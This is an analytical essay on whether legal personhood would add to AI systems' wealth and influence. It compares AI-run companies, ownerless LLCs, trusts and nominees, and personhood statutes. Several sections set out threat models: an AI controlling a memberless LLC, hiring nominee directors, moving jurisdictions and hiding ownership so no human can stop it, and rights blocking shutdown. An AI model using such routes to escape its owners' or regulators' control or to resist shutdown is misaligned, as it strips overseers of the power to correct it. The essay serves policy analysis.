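# Does Formal Legal Personhood Matter for AI Economic and Political Power?

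## What a legal person is, and what the dispute is about

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Every human is one, and so are companies, universities and states. AI systems are not. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it classes AI systems as legal objects, like cars and dogs. Some lawmakers and scholars want to change this, and others want to forbid the change in advance. Much of their disagreement is about whether AI systems would gain more wealth and political influence with a legal status of their own than without it.

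Suppose a software developer sets an AI agent (a language model with access to tools such as a browser and a payment account) to trade cryptocurrency and sell small programs online, and after a few months it has brought in $40,000. Agents can already create cryptocurrency wallets, as Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* notes, and any software that has a wallet's key can send the money anywhere. But being able to move money is different from owning it. If a customer sues for a refund, a thief empties the wallet, or the tax office wants its share, somebody has to establish who owns the money. Today the agent cannot own it. The $40,000 belongs to the developer, her employer, or a company she has set up for the purpose.

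### A bundle of powers

*Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) starts from the jurist John Chipman Gray's definition of a person, in the technical sense, as "a subject of legal rights and duties". On this definition, asking whether something should be a legal person means asking which rights and duties it can and should have. The answer varies with the kind of person; a company, for example, can own a factory but cannot vote. Solum adds that legal persons can usually own property, sue and be sued.

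For economic power, contracting and owing tax belong on that list too. The four do not always go together. Software already concludes trades and negotiates contracts, and Chesterman (2026) points out in *From Slaves to Synths?* that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law adopted by nearly every US state, validates those deals without recognising the software as a person. Roman slaves did business with a *peculium*, a fund their master let them manage, although they were legally property themselves. Admiralty courts hear cases against ships and can find a ship "guilty", in Solum's example; Alexander and colleagues read lawsuits against objects as a way to reach owners who are absent or unknown. Some US companies with a single owner hold property and go to court in their own name, while the owner by default owes the federal income tax on their profits.

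In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that societies give AI systems parts of the bundle as particular governance problems require, without first settling what an AI really is. "Personhood for AI" can therefore mean many things, and a claim about its effects is hard to judge without knowing which powers are in the bundle.

Lawyers also divide legal persons into two kinds. Humans are natural persons. Companies, churches, government bodies and the like are juridical persons, as are some temples and rivers, though Alexander and colleagues argue that the person in the river's case is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the water. The distinction matters for power because a state may dissolve a corporate person at its discretion but may not revoke a human's fundamental rights. *AI Rights with an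 Off-Switch* (2026) rests much of its argument on this difference. At least on paper, a government could withdraw juridical status it had granted to an AI, but it could not do the same to an AI that the law recognised in the way it recognises a human. Formal personhood, in either version, means that the law recognises the AI system itself as a legal person.

### Companies, trusts and stand-ins

Wealthy people seldom hold everything in their own names. The devices they use matter here because an AI could sit inside any of them.

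The limited liability company (LLC) is a US company form whose founders set most of its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. Its owners, called members, can run the business themselves or appoint a manager, who need not be an owner.

Limited liability is the rule that an entity's creditors can take the entity's assets but not its owner's. If the developer's trading business is an LLC and loses a lawsuit for $1 million, the claimants can take the company's $40,000 but not her house, unless a judge holds her personally liable because she used the company for fraud. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood itself as a similar grant, a separate pool of assets with a liability shield.

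The person who sets up a trust, the settlor, hands property to a trustee, who holds the legal title but must use the property for the benefit of somebody else, the beneficiary.

A nominee holds a title or office while someone else makes the decisions, like a director who signs whatever the real boss sends. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls an entity, even if the register lists someone else. Both terms rest on the idea of de facto control, the practical power to decide what a person, company or fund does, regardless of who holds the legal title.

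Solum described in 1992 how de facto control might pass to a machine without any change in the law. In his scenario, a program begins by helping a human trustee with investments, payments and tax returns. As the program improves, trusts in which the human overrides it do worse than the others, so settlors start to require the trustee to follow it. The trustee is then in effect a nominee. She signs what the program prepares, collects her fee, and spends so little time on each trust that she can serve thousands or tens of thousands of them. Nobody needs to ask about the program's legal status until a settlor wants to appoint the program in her place.

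### Four arrangements

The developer's $40,000 could end up in any of four legal arrangements.

The simplest is the one she starts with, in which the AI is a human's tool or agent. (Engineers call it an agent, but in law an agent is a person who acts for another, so software does not qualify.) She owns the money and is responsible for the AI's mistakes. Chesterman compares the program to a pen, and the writer is bound by what the pen writes even when it slips.

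She might instead set up an AI-run company, which holds the money while the AI makes the daily decisions. She owns the company, so she can still switch to a different AI, sell the business or pay herself the profits.

An ownerless entity has no human or corporate owner. The standard example is an LLC with no members, whose operating agreement commits it to do whatever an AI decides. Only the LLC is a legal person, but nobody has an owner's right to its profits or an owner's power to remove the AI. Lawyers disagree about whether courts would uphold this arrangement.

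Finally, the AI itself could be a legal person and hold the money directly. Chesterman has little doubt that a state could enact this, but thinks no state should for now. Legislators would have to decide what counts as one AI, since a single model can run as many copies at once. The nearest thing to a precedent is the "citizenship" that Saudi Arabia gave a humanoid robot called Sophia in 2017, which Chesterman considers a publicity stunt.

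| Arrangement | Who holds title to the money | Who takes the daily decisions | Who can claim the money, apart from creditors and the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool or agent of a human | The human | The AI, as far as the human lets it | The human |
| AI-run company with an owner | The company | The AI | The owner, through the company |
| Ownerless entity run by an AI | The entity | The AI | Nobody |
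| AI itself as a legal person | The AI | The AI | Nobody, unless the statute gives the AI an owner |

People who argue about these arrangements in public often confuse one row of the table with another. One Argentine bill, for example, has been taken for three of the four. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a "non-human corporation" that AI agents would own and operate, with human shareholders allowed but not required. That sounds like an ownerless entity. The bill he had sent to Congress goes less far. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* says the bill's "automated company" must have a human administrator to oversee operations, and *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions a human promoter with unlimited liability. This is much closer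 to an AI-run company under ordinary human supervision. Yet in late September, with the bill still in committee, Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* described it as granting legal personality to artificial intelligence.

### What the earlier debates were about

For most of its history the argument over AI personhood had little to do with wealth. Solum worked through two imaginary cases. The main objections to the first, the trustee program, concerned responsibility (who would compensate the beneficiaries if the program lost their money) and judgment (whether it could cope with changes the trust's terms didn't foresee). He thought insurance could cover negligence, perhaps more cheaply than for a human trustee. Crime was harder, because nobody can jail a program. But he noted that punishing companies is puzzling too, and that the simple system he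 had in mind couldn't steal anyway, though a footnote allows for a cleverer one that gets inside information from other AIs and breaks securities law. In the second case an AI claims constitutional rights for itself, and the issues were consciousness and whether a program can really mean anything.

In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament urged the European Commission to consider a "specific legal status for robots", under which the most advanced might one day count as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that this could let humans avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the victim, even if the car owned nothing and so could not pay.

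In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) traces how EU lawmakers retreated from electronic personhood and moved towards the AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and puts duties on the people and firms responsible for them. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a proposed separate directive on AI liability. Baeyaert distinguishes the question of who pays for harm from the question of who is a legal person, which the 2017 debate tended to blur. Legislators can make a manufacturer or an employer liable for what a machine does without giving the machine any legal status.

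Moral status remains the other half of the subject and still shapes pollsters' questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* cites a June 2026 survey of registered US voters in which 77% said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. These figures show how unpopular AI personhood is, but they are weaker evidence of what voters think of an LLC run by an AI.

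The dispute has since come to centre on property and contract. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, treats basic private law rights for AIs as a prerequisite for regulating very capable systems in other ways. Earlier critics of electronic persons worried that these defendants would have no money, but many critics now worry about AI systems that have a great deal of it.

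### Three views, and the comparison they need

One group argues that formal status would add little, because companies, trusts and nominees already let an AI do most of what a legal person can do. Its best-known members are the law professors Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki. Diego Duprat, who co-wrote Argentina's bill, made a more modest version of the point when he told CNA that automated companies already exist, citing cashierless supermarkets.

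A second group, which includes Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, expects personhood to speed up the growth of AI wealth and influence, because an AI that owned property outright would not need a human to hold property for it. Daily Maverick reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, replying to Milei, warned that personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political system and leave no human to hold accountable.

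A third group expects AI systems to be active in the economy with or without legal status, and sees that status as a way to bring them within reach of the law. A registered entity can owe tax, pay fines and lose its assets. Milei made a similar argument in his answer to Harari, and Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have designed a type of company for this purpose, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run.

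All three claims are about the difference legal status makes, so testing them requires holding the AI's abilities fixed and changing only the law. An AI that trades very well will make somebody rich under any of the four arrangements, so a forecast that AI will control vast sums is not evidence that personhood is dangerous. Officials' ability to fine and dissolve registered entities is not evidence for personhood either, because they can already do this to companies with an AI in charge.

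Suppose the AI is about to put all of the $40,000 into a risky trade that the developer wants to stop. If she owns the company, she has the legal right to tell the bank to freeze the account. If the AI is a legal person with no owner, the account belongs to the AI, and she has no more say over it than a stranger. But as long as she goes along with every trade, the account looks the same in both cases, and the AI loses little by not being a legal person.

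The answer also depends on what personhood is compared with. Personhood removes someone who could say no to the AI if the alternative is a company with an attentive owner. But if the alternative is an ownerless LLC that really works, there is no owner to remove, and personhood mostly changes which register the AI appears on and which taxes and penalties apply. Much of the disagreement between the first two groups is therefore about company law, and whether the ownerless entity is usable in practice or only theoretical.

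## The view that companies, trusts and nominees already give AI enough

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software doesn't need to be a legal person, because it can use a company that is one. If an LLC's operating agreement commits the company to follow a program's decisions, and nobody inside the company can overrule the program, the program is in nearly the same position as a legal person. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) calls this "a very close surrogate for legal personhood". His claim covers only the powers of private law, not constitutional rights such as free speech.

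Much of his case does not require an unusual company. In an earlier article he pointed out that an AI with one willing human collaborator can already do a great deal, because the human can sign on its behalf. That is hard to dispute, but his further claim that US law lets the human leave is contested.

### How the last owner leaves

The developer with the $40,000 would proceed like this:

1. She forms an LLC, files the paperwork with the state and becomes its only member.
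2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will take the actions her trading program determines, on any conditions she cares to write in.
3. She transfers the $40,000 to the LLC, along with the program, the rights in its code and the computer it runs on.
4. She resigns as a member.

The LLC is still on the state's register and still owns the money, but it has no members. Only the agreement governs it internally, and the agreement points to the program. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 comparative study that Bayern wrote with Burri and four other European and British lawyers, calls the idea behind step 2 the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". Founders can write an agreement that adopts the output of almost any system as the company's acts, as long as people can check what the output is.

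The program can be simple. One of Bayern's examples is an online broker that buys and resells cloud storage by fixed rules. The broker would need a way to answer lawsuits, since a defendant who fails to respond loses by default, but the founder could put a lawyer on retainer with power only to defend the company.

Steps 1 and 3 are routine, but step 4 is difficult. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has suggested that contracts which defer to algorithms may be too vague to enforce, which would threaten step 2. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make hers as precise as she likes.

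### What the statutes allow

Bayern relies partly on section 701(a)(4) of New York's LLC law. An LLC dissolves when it has no members, but the section allows a gap of 180 days, or such "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". When a sole owner dies, this ordinarily gives the owner's legal representative time to agree to carry on the business and bring in a new member. Bayern reasons that if the founder may choose the period in the operating agreement, she may choose one that never ends.

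This relies heavily on a grace period. The New York provision delays dissolution while someone finds a replacement member, but the developer never wants a replacement.

Bayern has stronger support in the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have followed. Under the act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but this rule isn't on the act's list of dissolution rules that founders may not change. According to an official comment from 2013, every dissolution rule in the section is optional except those on dissolution by a court or by the state. Virginia's statute goes further. It lets people create an LLC with no members and sets no default limit on how long it can stay that way. Such provisions exist for "shelf" companies, which an agent registers in advance and sells later. Bayern admits that a shelf company differs from one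 that trades by itself, but it does show that a memberless LLC isn't a contradiction in terms.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, generally sides with Bayern but calls his reading questionable under both the New York law and the uniform act. He prefers a fallback that Bayern also proposed, in which the founder creates two LLCs with the same operating agreement, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each LLC then has one member, so the rules about memberless companies don't apply. LoPucki thinks this "dyad" is probably possible under the LLC law of every US state, or nearly every one. Older company law was stricter about circular ownership. In Delaware, for example, a corporation's majority-owned subsidiary may not vote the parent's shares, because directors could use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and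 the program can stay in charge without either LLC voting.

A different fallback keeps humans in the company but leaves them unable to interfere. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to become members of an LLC in which any new decision needs the agreement of 990. For another small sum, 20 of them promise always to vote no, so no new decision can pass. Four people who sympathise with the project could get much the same result by requiring unanimity before anyone interferes with the program, and by promising one another not to ask a court to dissolve the company. By contrast, Bayern says, the AI has no real freedom if the founder simply stays on as sole member, because she can normally rewrite the agreement whenever she likes and take the money for herself.

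### Would a court go along?

Matthew Scherer, the most persistent critic of the memberless LLC, attacked it in a series of blog posts in 2017 and a law review article in 2019. Bayern wrote his 2019 essay largely to answer him.

Scherer argues mainly from what legislators meant. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading a company with no members is no longer an LLC. The law also refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer takes as a sign that legislators wanted humans in ultimate control. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a specific section on companies without members is such a context. Bayern also points out that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and nobody thinks the pronouns make this illegal. Bayern has the stronger argument about the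 wording. But legislators who accepted companies as managers could still have assumed that a human ultimately controlled those companies, and a judge who cares about purpose more than text might require this.

The two also disagree about what dissolution does. Scherer quotes a 1934 New York decision in which the court called it a company's "utter extinction". Bayern points out that the state's highest court reversed that decision a year later. Under modern statutes, a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone winds it up by selling its assets, collecting what it is owed and, if necessary, going to court. Winding up can take years, and people who were never members can conduct it, so Bayern argues that a program might even control a company that has already dissolved. This reply is weaker than it seems, because winding up is meant to end a business. Bayern and colleagues themselves ask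 whether a company in that phase could make new contracts, and how far a court should let anyone stretch rules written for a temporary situation.

Another objection is that a court may refuse to read a statute literally if the result is absurd. Bayern suspects that this is Scherer's real objection, and that he simply finds the idea too crazy. Bayern responds by asking how a case would come up, since nobody has to announce that an LLC has lost its last member. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. It is unclear what they have lost, or whether the seller should get the house back and keep the price as well. An online service might have completed millions of transactions by then, and a judge who would have rejected the scheme in the abstract may not want to undo them all.

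Bayern's answer is a good one, but he has chosen a plaintiff with no case. An unpaid creditor has an ordinary reason to sue. The founder's heirs might have one too, since LoPucki notes that a few courts have treated the people who set up a corporation as its owners when it never issued any shares. He suggests avoiding this by having a company set up the entity, renounce all rights in it and dissolve. Unlike the neighbours, a state official wouldn't need to show a personal injury. Bayern accepts that the state can regulate a memberless LLC, sue it or seek its dissolution, as it can with any other LLC.

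His last argument is that the arrangement would be hard to challenge in practice. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would have to discover the arrangement before attacking it. Those behind the LLC could then redraft the agreement, or could have named a false member from the start. Enforcement would surely be hard, but that does not show that the law allows the arrangement. An AI whose company depends on a false filing is worse off than a legal person, because the arrangement may not survive if someone discovers it.

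### Stricter rules abroad

Daniel Häusermann, who co-wrote the 2017 study, examined the same problem under Swiss law and reached a less permissive conclusion. Every Swiss entity under private law must have a supreme governing body made up of humans. In a stock corporation this is the board, which cannot delegate its duty of oversight. An AI may make the management decisions, but a director who leaves everything to it may be liable for its actions as if they were her own. A director who properly delegates to human managers is liable only for how she chooses, instructs and supervises them.

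So Swiss law keeps in place a human director who has the power to stop the AI and a reason to use it. But Häusermann notes that the shareholder could agree to cover the director's losses. A director with that promise might be content to do nothing.

The nearest Swiss equivalent of a memberless LLC is the foundation, a fund dedicated to a purpose, which never has members. An AI could run one that, say, preserved an archive for the public. But the foundation would need a human board and permanent supervision by a government authority. A foundation that existed only to keep its own AI running might be invalid because it would benefit nobody.

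German lawyers have argued about the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, a limited company with no members, since Max Hachenburg published on it in 1915. Most now accept that such a company can exist for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of the main objections to letting it exist longer is that a company without members has no way of making decisions. Bayern and colleagues observe that an AI would provide one.

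| Legal form | Who has to be there | What stands in the way of an AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| US LLC, as Bayern reads the statutes | Nobody, once it exists | Default time limits, which he thinks founders can change |
| Swiss stock corporation | A shareholder and a human director | The director's non-delegable duties and personal liability |
| Swiss foundation | A board of at least three humans | Government supervision; the purpose must benefit someone |
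| German GmbH | A human director and, in the long run, a member | Dissolution after a transitional period, on the prevailing view |
| UK limited liability partnership | Two members, which may both be companies | Winding up by creditors; removal from the register for missed filings |

In the British case, both members would have to resign at the same moment, because a sole remaining member who lets the partnership carry on for more than six months becomes personally liable. The partnership would then have no member to authenticate its accounts, and the registrar could eventually strike it off. Bayern and colleagues conclude that none of the foreign forms is as flexible as the American LLC.

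### LoPucki's four claims

LoPucki agrees with Bayern about much of the law. But Bayern saw few drawbacks in letting people experiment with such companies, while LoPucki thinks they greatly increase the danger that AI poses to humanity. LoPucki makes four claims about why governments will struggle to control these companies.

**Algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of entity.** Bayern had thought they could not control an ordinary corporation, because its directors must be human. LoPucki noticed that Delaware makes the board optional, so he formed a company, BA 230 Corporation, to check. Its charter provides that it has no board and that an LLC manages it. Delaware accepted the charter, and later an annual tax report that named no director, and in August 2017 still listed the company as in good standing. This shows that a filing office will accept such a company, but not whether a court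 would uphold the arrangement if someone challenged it.

LoPucki then surveyed eight places abroad: Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Cayman Islands, a free-trade zone in the United Arab Emirates, Japan, India and China. All eight require a company to have a member or shareholder, which can be another company. Five require a human to act for the company, and the United Kingdom requires at least one human director. Except in Switzerland and China, he regards these humans as mere agents, whom an algorithm could hire, instruct and replace. He may be right, but an AI that needs a person's signature does not have exclusive control of the company.

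**Entities can change their governing law quickly.** Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company was formed governs its internal affairs. If Virginia allows an LLC with no members, a court in Ohio will normally accept that. Bayern relies heavily on this doctrine because it means only one state has to accept his reading. LoPucki adds that the place of formation determines how much the founders must disclose and whether any humans must take part.

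A company can change its place of incorporation without moving its operations. It can sell its assets to a new company elsewhere and dissolve, merge into a foreign company, or convert into one by filing a form. Six of LoPucki's eight jurisdictions offered at least one route in and one out, while Japan and China offered none. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register a branch of a company formed in Britain, even though the company did no business in Britain and its owners had formed it there to avoid Danish capital rules.

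The doctrine covers only how a company runs itself. It doesn't stop Ohio from requiring a licence from a business that trades there, or from seizing assets within its borders, as LoPucki says. Countries may also stop recognising foreign companies once some of them have no humans in them. Bayern and colleagues suspect that recognition depends on familiarity with the foreign form and with what people use it for.

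**Governments cannot tell who controls the entities they register.** To form a Delaware corporation, someone must name an incorporator and a registered agent, and must give the agent a contact person. None of the three has to know who the beneficial owner is. LoPucki also reports an experiment led by J.C. Sharman, whose team sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 incorporation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. These findings are old, and the law has since changed. Congress passed a disclosure statute, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it.

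**Competition between governments prevents reform.** States profit from selling company charters, which brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. A state that banned algorithmic control would lose business to states that didn't, and the companies it targeted could leave, so LoPucki concludes that no ban can work until practically every jurisdiction has adopted it. This is the most important of his four claims and the least legal, because it is a prediction about politics. Congress could bind all fifty states at once. The history of the disclosure statute gives some support to both sides, since Congress did act but the executive then undid much of the statute.

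LoPucki agrees that an AI personhood statute is unnecessary, because an AI can get most of the benefit of legal personhood by controlling a company. He fits awkwardly with others who think formal status would add little, because he considers that benefit very large. An algorithm with no company could extort a ransom in bitcoin, but it would struggle to lease an office with the proceeds, open a bank account or take a debtor to court.

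LoPucki also rejects Bayern's argument that removing the last human changes nothing. Unlike an algorithm, a human who runs a criminal company for an AI may lose her nerve, can go to prison, and cannot be copied into ten jurisdictions overnight. If LoPucki is right, the important legal distinction is whether a company still has a human who can interfere, and an AI might run a company without one even if the law gives it no new status.

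### Trusts and nominees

Trusts and nominees are older than the LLC and do not depend on a clever reading of a statute. They also leave more power with a human.

A trust gives the AI influence over money that neither it nor its developer legally owns. She could give the $40,000 to a trustee to invest for her niece's benefit, with instructions to follow the program's recommendations. This involves nothing unusual and is close to the arrangement Solum described in 1992. Bayern mentions trust law only briefly, as another area of law that might give algorithms legal powers.

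But the bank takes instructions from the trustee, and if she decides that the program has gone wrong and stops following it, the program can't sue her. The niece might sue, or a court might replace the trustee, but either would be enforcing the niece's interests. The trustee also owes duties to the niece, so "the program told me to" is a weak defence if the trade was reckless. A trust therefore suits an AI that manages money for people, but it is a poor way for an AI to build up wealth that no human can claim.

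A nominee can appear and sign documents on the AI's behalf. The law requires company directors to act in what they believe to be the company's interests, but LoPucki describes a large trade, much of it offshore, in directors who do as they are told. Journalists found two people who were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. One standard contract requires the director to act only on the owner's written instructions and to resign within seven days if the owner asks. Some nominees instead sign a power of attorney that lets the real boss act in their place. In Delaware, a majority shareholder can usually dismiss a director in writing without notice.

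If an AI-controlled LLC holds those shares, it can hire a nominee director, instruct her by email and replace her if she refuses. She need never learn that no human is sending the instructions. But she has a director's authority until she is removed, and she can tell others what she knows. LoPucki cites a World Bank study in which financial crime investigators said that amateur front men usually confess when the police arrive.

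That example depends on the LLC. Nominees can help an AI that already controls a legal entity do more, but they are a weak substitute for the entity, because an AI by itself cannot enforce a contract with a nominee. If the developer makes her cousin the nominal owner of the business and then dies, the cousin can ignore the program and spend the $40,000. The program has no claim against him, though the developer's estate might.

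Companies, trusts and nominees are even weaker substitutes for legal personhood on the stock market. Anyone who controls more than 5% of a listed US company must disclose the stake. LoPucki, who usually thinks algorithms could get away with a lot, thinks an algorithmic entity would have to commit securities fraud to control a public company without revealing its nature.

### Companies governed by blockchain

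Some states explicitly allow software to help govern companies. In 2018, Vermont created a type of LLC that can be governed "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology, a shared ledger on which programs can carry out votes and payments automatically. In 2021, Wyoming passed a statute for "decentralized autonomous organizations", LLCs whose articles can leave some of the management to an algorithm.

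Bayern cites the Vermont law as evidence that policymakers now actively encourage unusual structures, even ones that take discretion away from human managers. The law supports his second step, in which the founder hands decisions to software, much more than his fourth, which leaves the company with no members. A state can let a program count members' votes and still require a company to have members, and Wyoming's statute calls for at least one.

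Blockchain organisations have also had trouble fixing bad rules in their software, because they were designed so that nobody had the power to change them. Any ownerless company would have the same problem. Bayern and colleagues expect an AI in that position to hire a programmer. The programmer might then be the only person with real influence over the company, despite holding no office in it.

### From possible to actual

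Daniel Gervais and John Nay brought the argument to a wider audience in *Science* in 2023. They thought the legal system might be more ready for AI agents than many people believe, and that putting an AI inside a legal entity could reduce bad behaviour by giving plaintiffs and regulators a target. LoPucki had warned about the legal possibility that Bayern described, but Gervais and Nay hoped it would help control AI. Nay has since worked on Delaware's plan for a company run by an AI agent.

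None of these writers offers evidence that ownerless AI companies are common, or cites a court that has upheld one. Bayern's essay is about what courts would do if asked. LoPucki says somebody is guaranteed to create such companies, because terrorists, donors who distrust charities, people who want to avoid liability, and the merely curious all might. He may be right that somebody will, but most people who own a profitable program would like to keep the profits, and the developer in the example gives up $40,000 and everything the program earns afterwards. She could write a monthly payment to herself into the agreement, but then a human would again have a financial interest in what the company does. Häusermann expects more demand for AI-run entities with human aims, such as profit or charity, than for entities that benefit no human.

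The claim that nobody could stop them is also weaker than it first appears. Bayern says that we "probably could not prevent this structure from arising", but he is talking about the paperwork that creates an LLC. Once the LLC exists, creditors can sue it and officials can go after its assets. LoPucki makes a stronger claim, but he openly assumes, for the purposes of his article, that governments will not succeed in regulating the algorithms themselves by finding and shutting down those that break the rules. He concedes that such regulation could succeed.

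## The view that personhood would speed AI accumulation of wealth and influence

Bayern saw little harm in an ownerless company run by an AI. Some opponents of AI personhood see such a company as an indirect way to grant personhood. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) warn that AI systems could become persons "either directly or by proxy", and they object to both. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that giving AI almost any right would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. The name recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets so much happiness from every resource that a strict utilitarian would have to give it everything.

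People in this group have worried about company law for some time. In *Human Indignity* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated the loophole that Bayern and LoPucki describe as a way for software to gain legal personhood, and he asked how that would affect human safety and dignity. Some of these writers' arguments apply to any AI that has escaped its owner, and others only to an AI that the law itself treats as a person, because they use "personhood" for both.

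### What rights are for

Hoel and Aguirre consider two routes to personhood. The first is the human one, which they think requires a conscious subject that lasts over time and can feel happiness and pain. They don't rule out artificial consciousness, but they think today's neural networks are unlikely to have it. Even if the networks were conscious, they say, their consciousness would be the wrong kind, particularly as leading systems come to work more like swarms than individuals.

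The second route is the corporate one, which Hoel and Aguirre trace to Pope Innocent IV. His commentary of 1250 is traditionally credited with the idea that a monastery could be a *persona ficta*, or fictional person. A monastery had no soul, so its rights were different in kind from a human's. Hoel and Aguirre fear that this distinction would not last for AI.

They also divide rights into powers, such as voting and holding property, and protections, such as the ban on arbitrary imprisonment. Hoel (2026) concludes in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that AI rights inherently mean loss of control, because rights exist to give "freedom from control, along with substantial powers to act in the world".

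Adult humans have legal rights and no owner, but companies have both. A company's rights protect it from outsiders, while its owners keep control. It can own a billion dollars and sue people, and its shareholders can still vote to close it. Much of the danger Hoel describes therefore comes from an AI having no owner, and giving it rights is only one way to bring that about.

### Property that no owner can take back

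An owner who takes money out of a business slows its growth. Suppose the developer's trading company earns 20% a year on its $40,000 and she spends half the profit. After twenty years, ignoring tax, the company has about $269,000. If nobody takes anything out, it has about $1.5 million. An AI that owned the business outright could reinvest everything indefinitely, because it would have no rent to pay or children to support. Harari, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, has this sort of business in mind when he warns that companies without humans "could become the most successful corporations in the world".

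The comparison is a little unfair to human owners, since many of them reinvest too, and the profit that the developer spends goes to other people. But removing the owner would certainly change who has a claim on the money. A human owner may one day sell up, give the $1.5 million away or die and leave it to her family, whereas an AI with no owner would keep it.

None of this needs formal personhood if Bayern reads the statutes correctly, because the LLC that the developer leaves in Bayern's fourth step would keep its profits in the same way. If Scherer's reading is correct, a personhood statute would make this possible. Personhood would also make the AI's title more secure, because the title would no longer depend on a contested reading of a grace period or on a false name in a filing.

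A legislature could answer this argument by granting only some of the rights that come with personhood, as Leibo and colleagues propose. A statute might let an AI hold property up to a cap, for ten years, or only if a human owner has the final claim to it. A cap seems more useful than a power to revoke the status later, because it applies before the AI becomes rich. A government that waits until then will face opposition from the AI's lawyers and lobbyists. Revocation also leaves open who gets the AI's money.

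In the Future of Life Institute's article, Mark Brakel also expects companies to set up AI persons, have them take risks the companies would not take themselves, and let them fail when things go wrong. He compares this to setting up a foreign subsidiary, but the comparison weakens his point because a subsidiary pays its parent the profits as well as shielding it from losses. A firm would have no shareholder's claim on the profits of an AI person with no owner, so it would have to extract them through licence fees or some other contract. Unless the statute let firms own AI persons, most firms that wanted protection from losses would do better with a subsidiary.

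### Protection against shutdown and seizure

A developer can delete her trading program today for any reason, but she could not if the program had a right to exist. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have all voiced the fear that AI rights would make it illegal to shut AI systems down. A right to exist would also affect wealth, because an AI that nobody may shut down can keep earning, and the more it has, the more it can spend on avoiding human control.

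An ownerless LLC offers a weaker form of this protection. The LLC owns the code and the computer, so a stranger who wipes the disk has damaged its property, and its lawyer can sue him. But an unpaid creditor can have the computer seized and the code sold. If the program relies on a language model that another company hosts, that company may also be able to end the service.

Making the AI a juridical person, like a company, would not necessarily change much here, since companies can go bankrupt and states can dissolve them. Only the kind of personhood humans have would clearly forbid people from selling or deleting the AI. This mechanism therefore depends on formal status more than the others do, but neither Argentina's bill nor Delaware's draft would create the kind of status it requires.

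*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* responds to this fear by supposing that some future AI is a natural person with a nearly absolute right to continued existence, then examining what US law would allow. Courts routinely balance one party's rights against another's, and here they would weigh the AI's right against the human right to protection from catastrophic harm. Due process would govern how officials made and reviewed the decision to switch it off. The argument also depends on the difference between deleting an AI and suspending it. If engineers save the system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its current state, they can restart it later, so suspension doesn't end its existence. The article concludes that in almost every situation that matters for safety, the law would permit a mandatory off-switch that suspends the AI, subject to regular review. Permanent deletion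 would be harder to justify.

This reply is persuasive about dangerous AI but much less so about rich AI. The balance favours humans because the threatened harm is catastrophic, and an AI that lawfully makes a great deal of money poses no such threat. At present, its developer needs no reason to stop it. If the AI were a natural person, the developer would need a very good reason, and the AI would presumably still own its money while it was suspended.

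Some supporters of AI rights think the power to switch an AI off at will is itself dangerous. *AI Rights for Human Safety* assumes, as Hoel and Aguirre might, that highly capable AI systems will by default have goals humans don't share, and that the resulting conflict could turn violent. It argues that existing law makes the conflict worse.

### One grant of status, millions of holders

Brakel points out that there is only one of any given river, and that even a huge company moves at the speed of the humans who direct it. But engineers could copy one AI thousands or millions of times overnight, and the near-identical copies would have much the same interests. The principle of "one person, one vote" depends on nobody being able to mass-produce persons. Hoel concludes that AIs with the vote would soon outvote everyone else.

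Voting is the most alarming example and the easiest to deal with. An ownerless LLC has no vote, and lawmakers could make AIs persons for business purposes without letting them vote. Leibo and colleagues consider, among other combinations, an AI that officials can punish but that cannot vote. The objection is a good one against giving AIs full citizenship, which some campaigners want, but a weak one against letting them own property.

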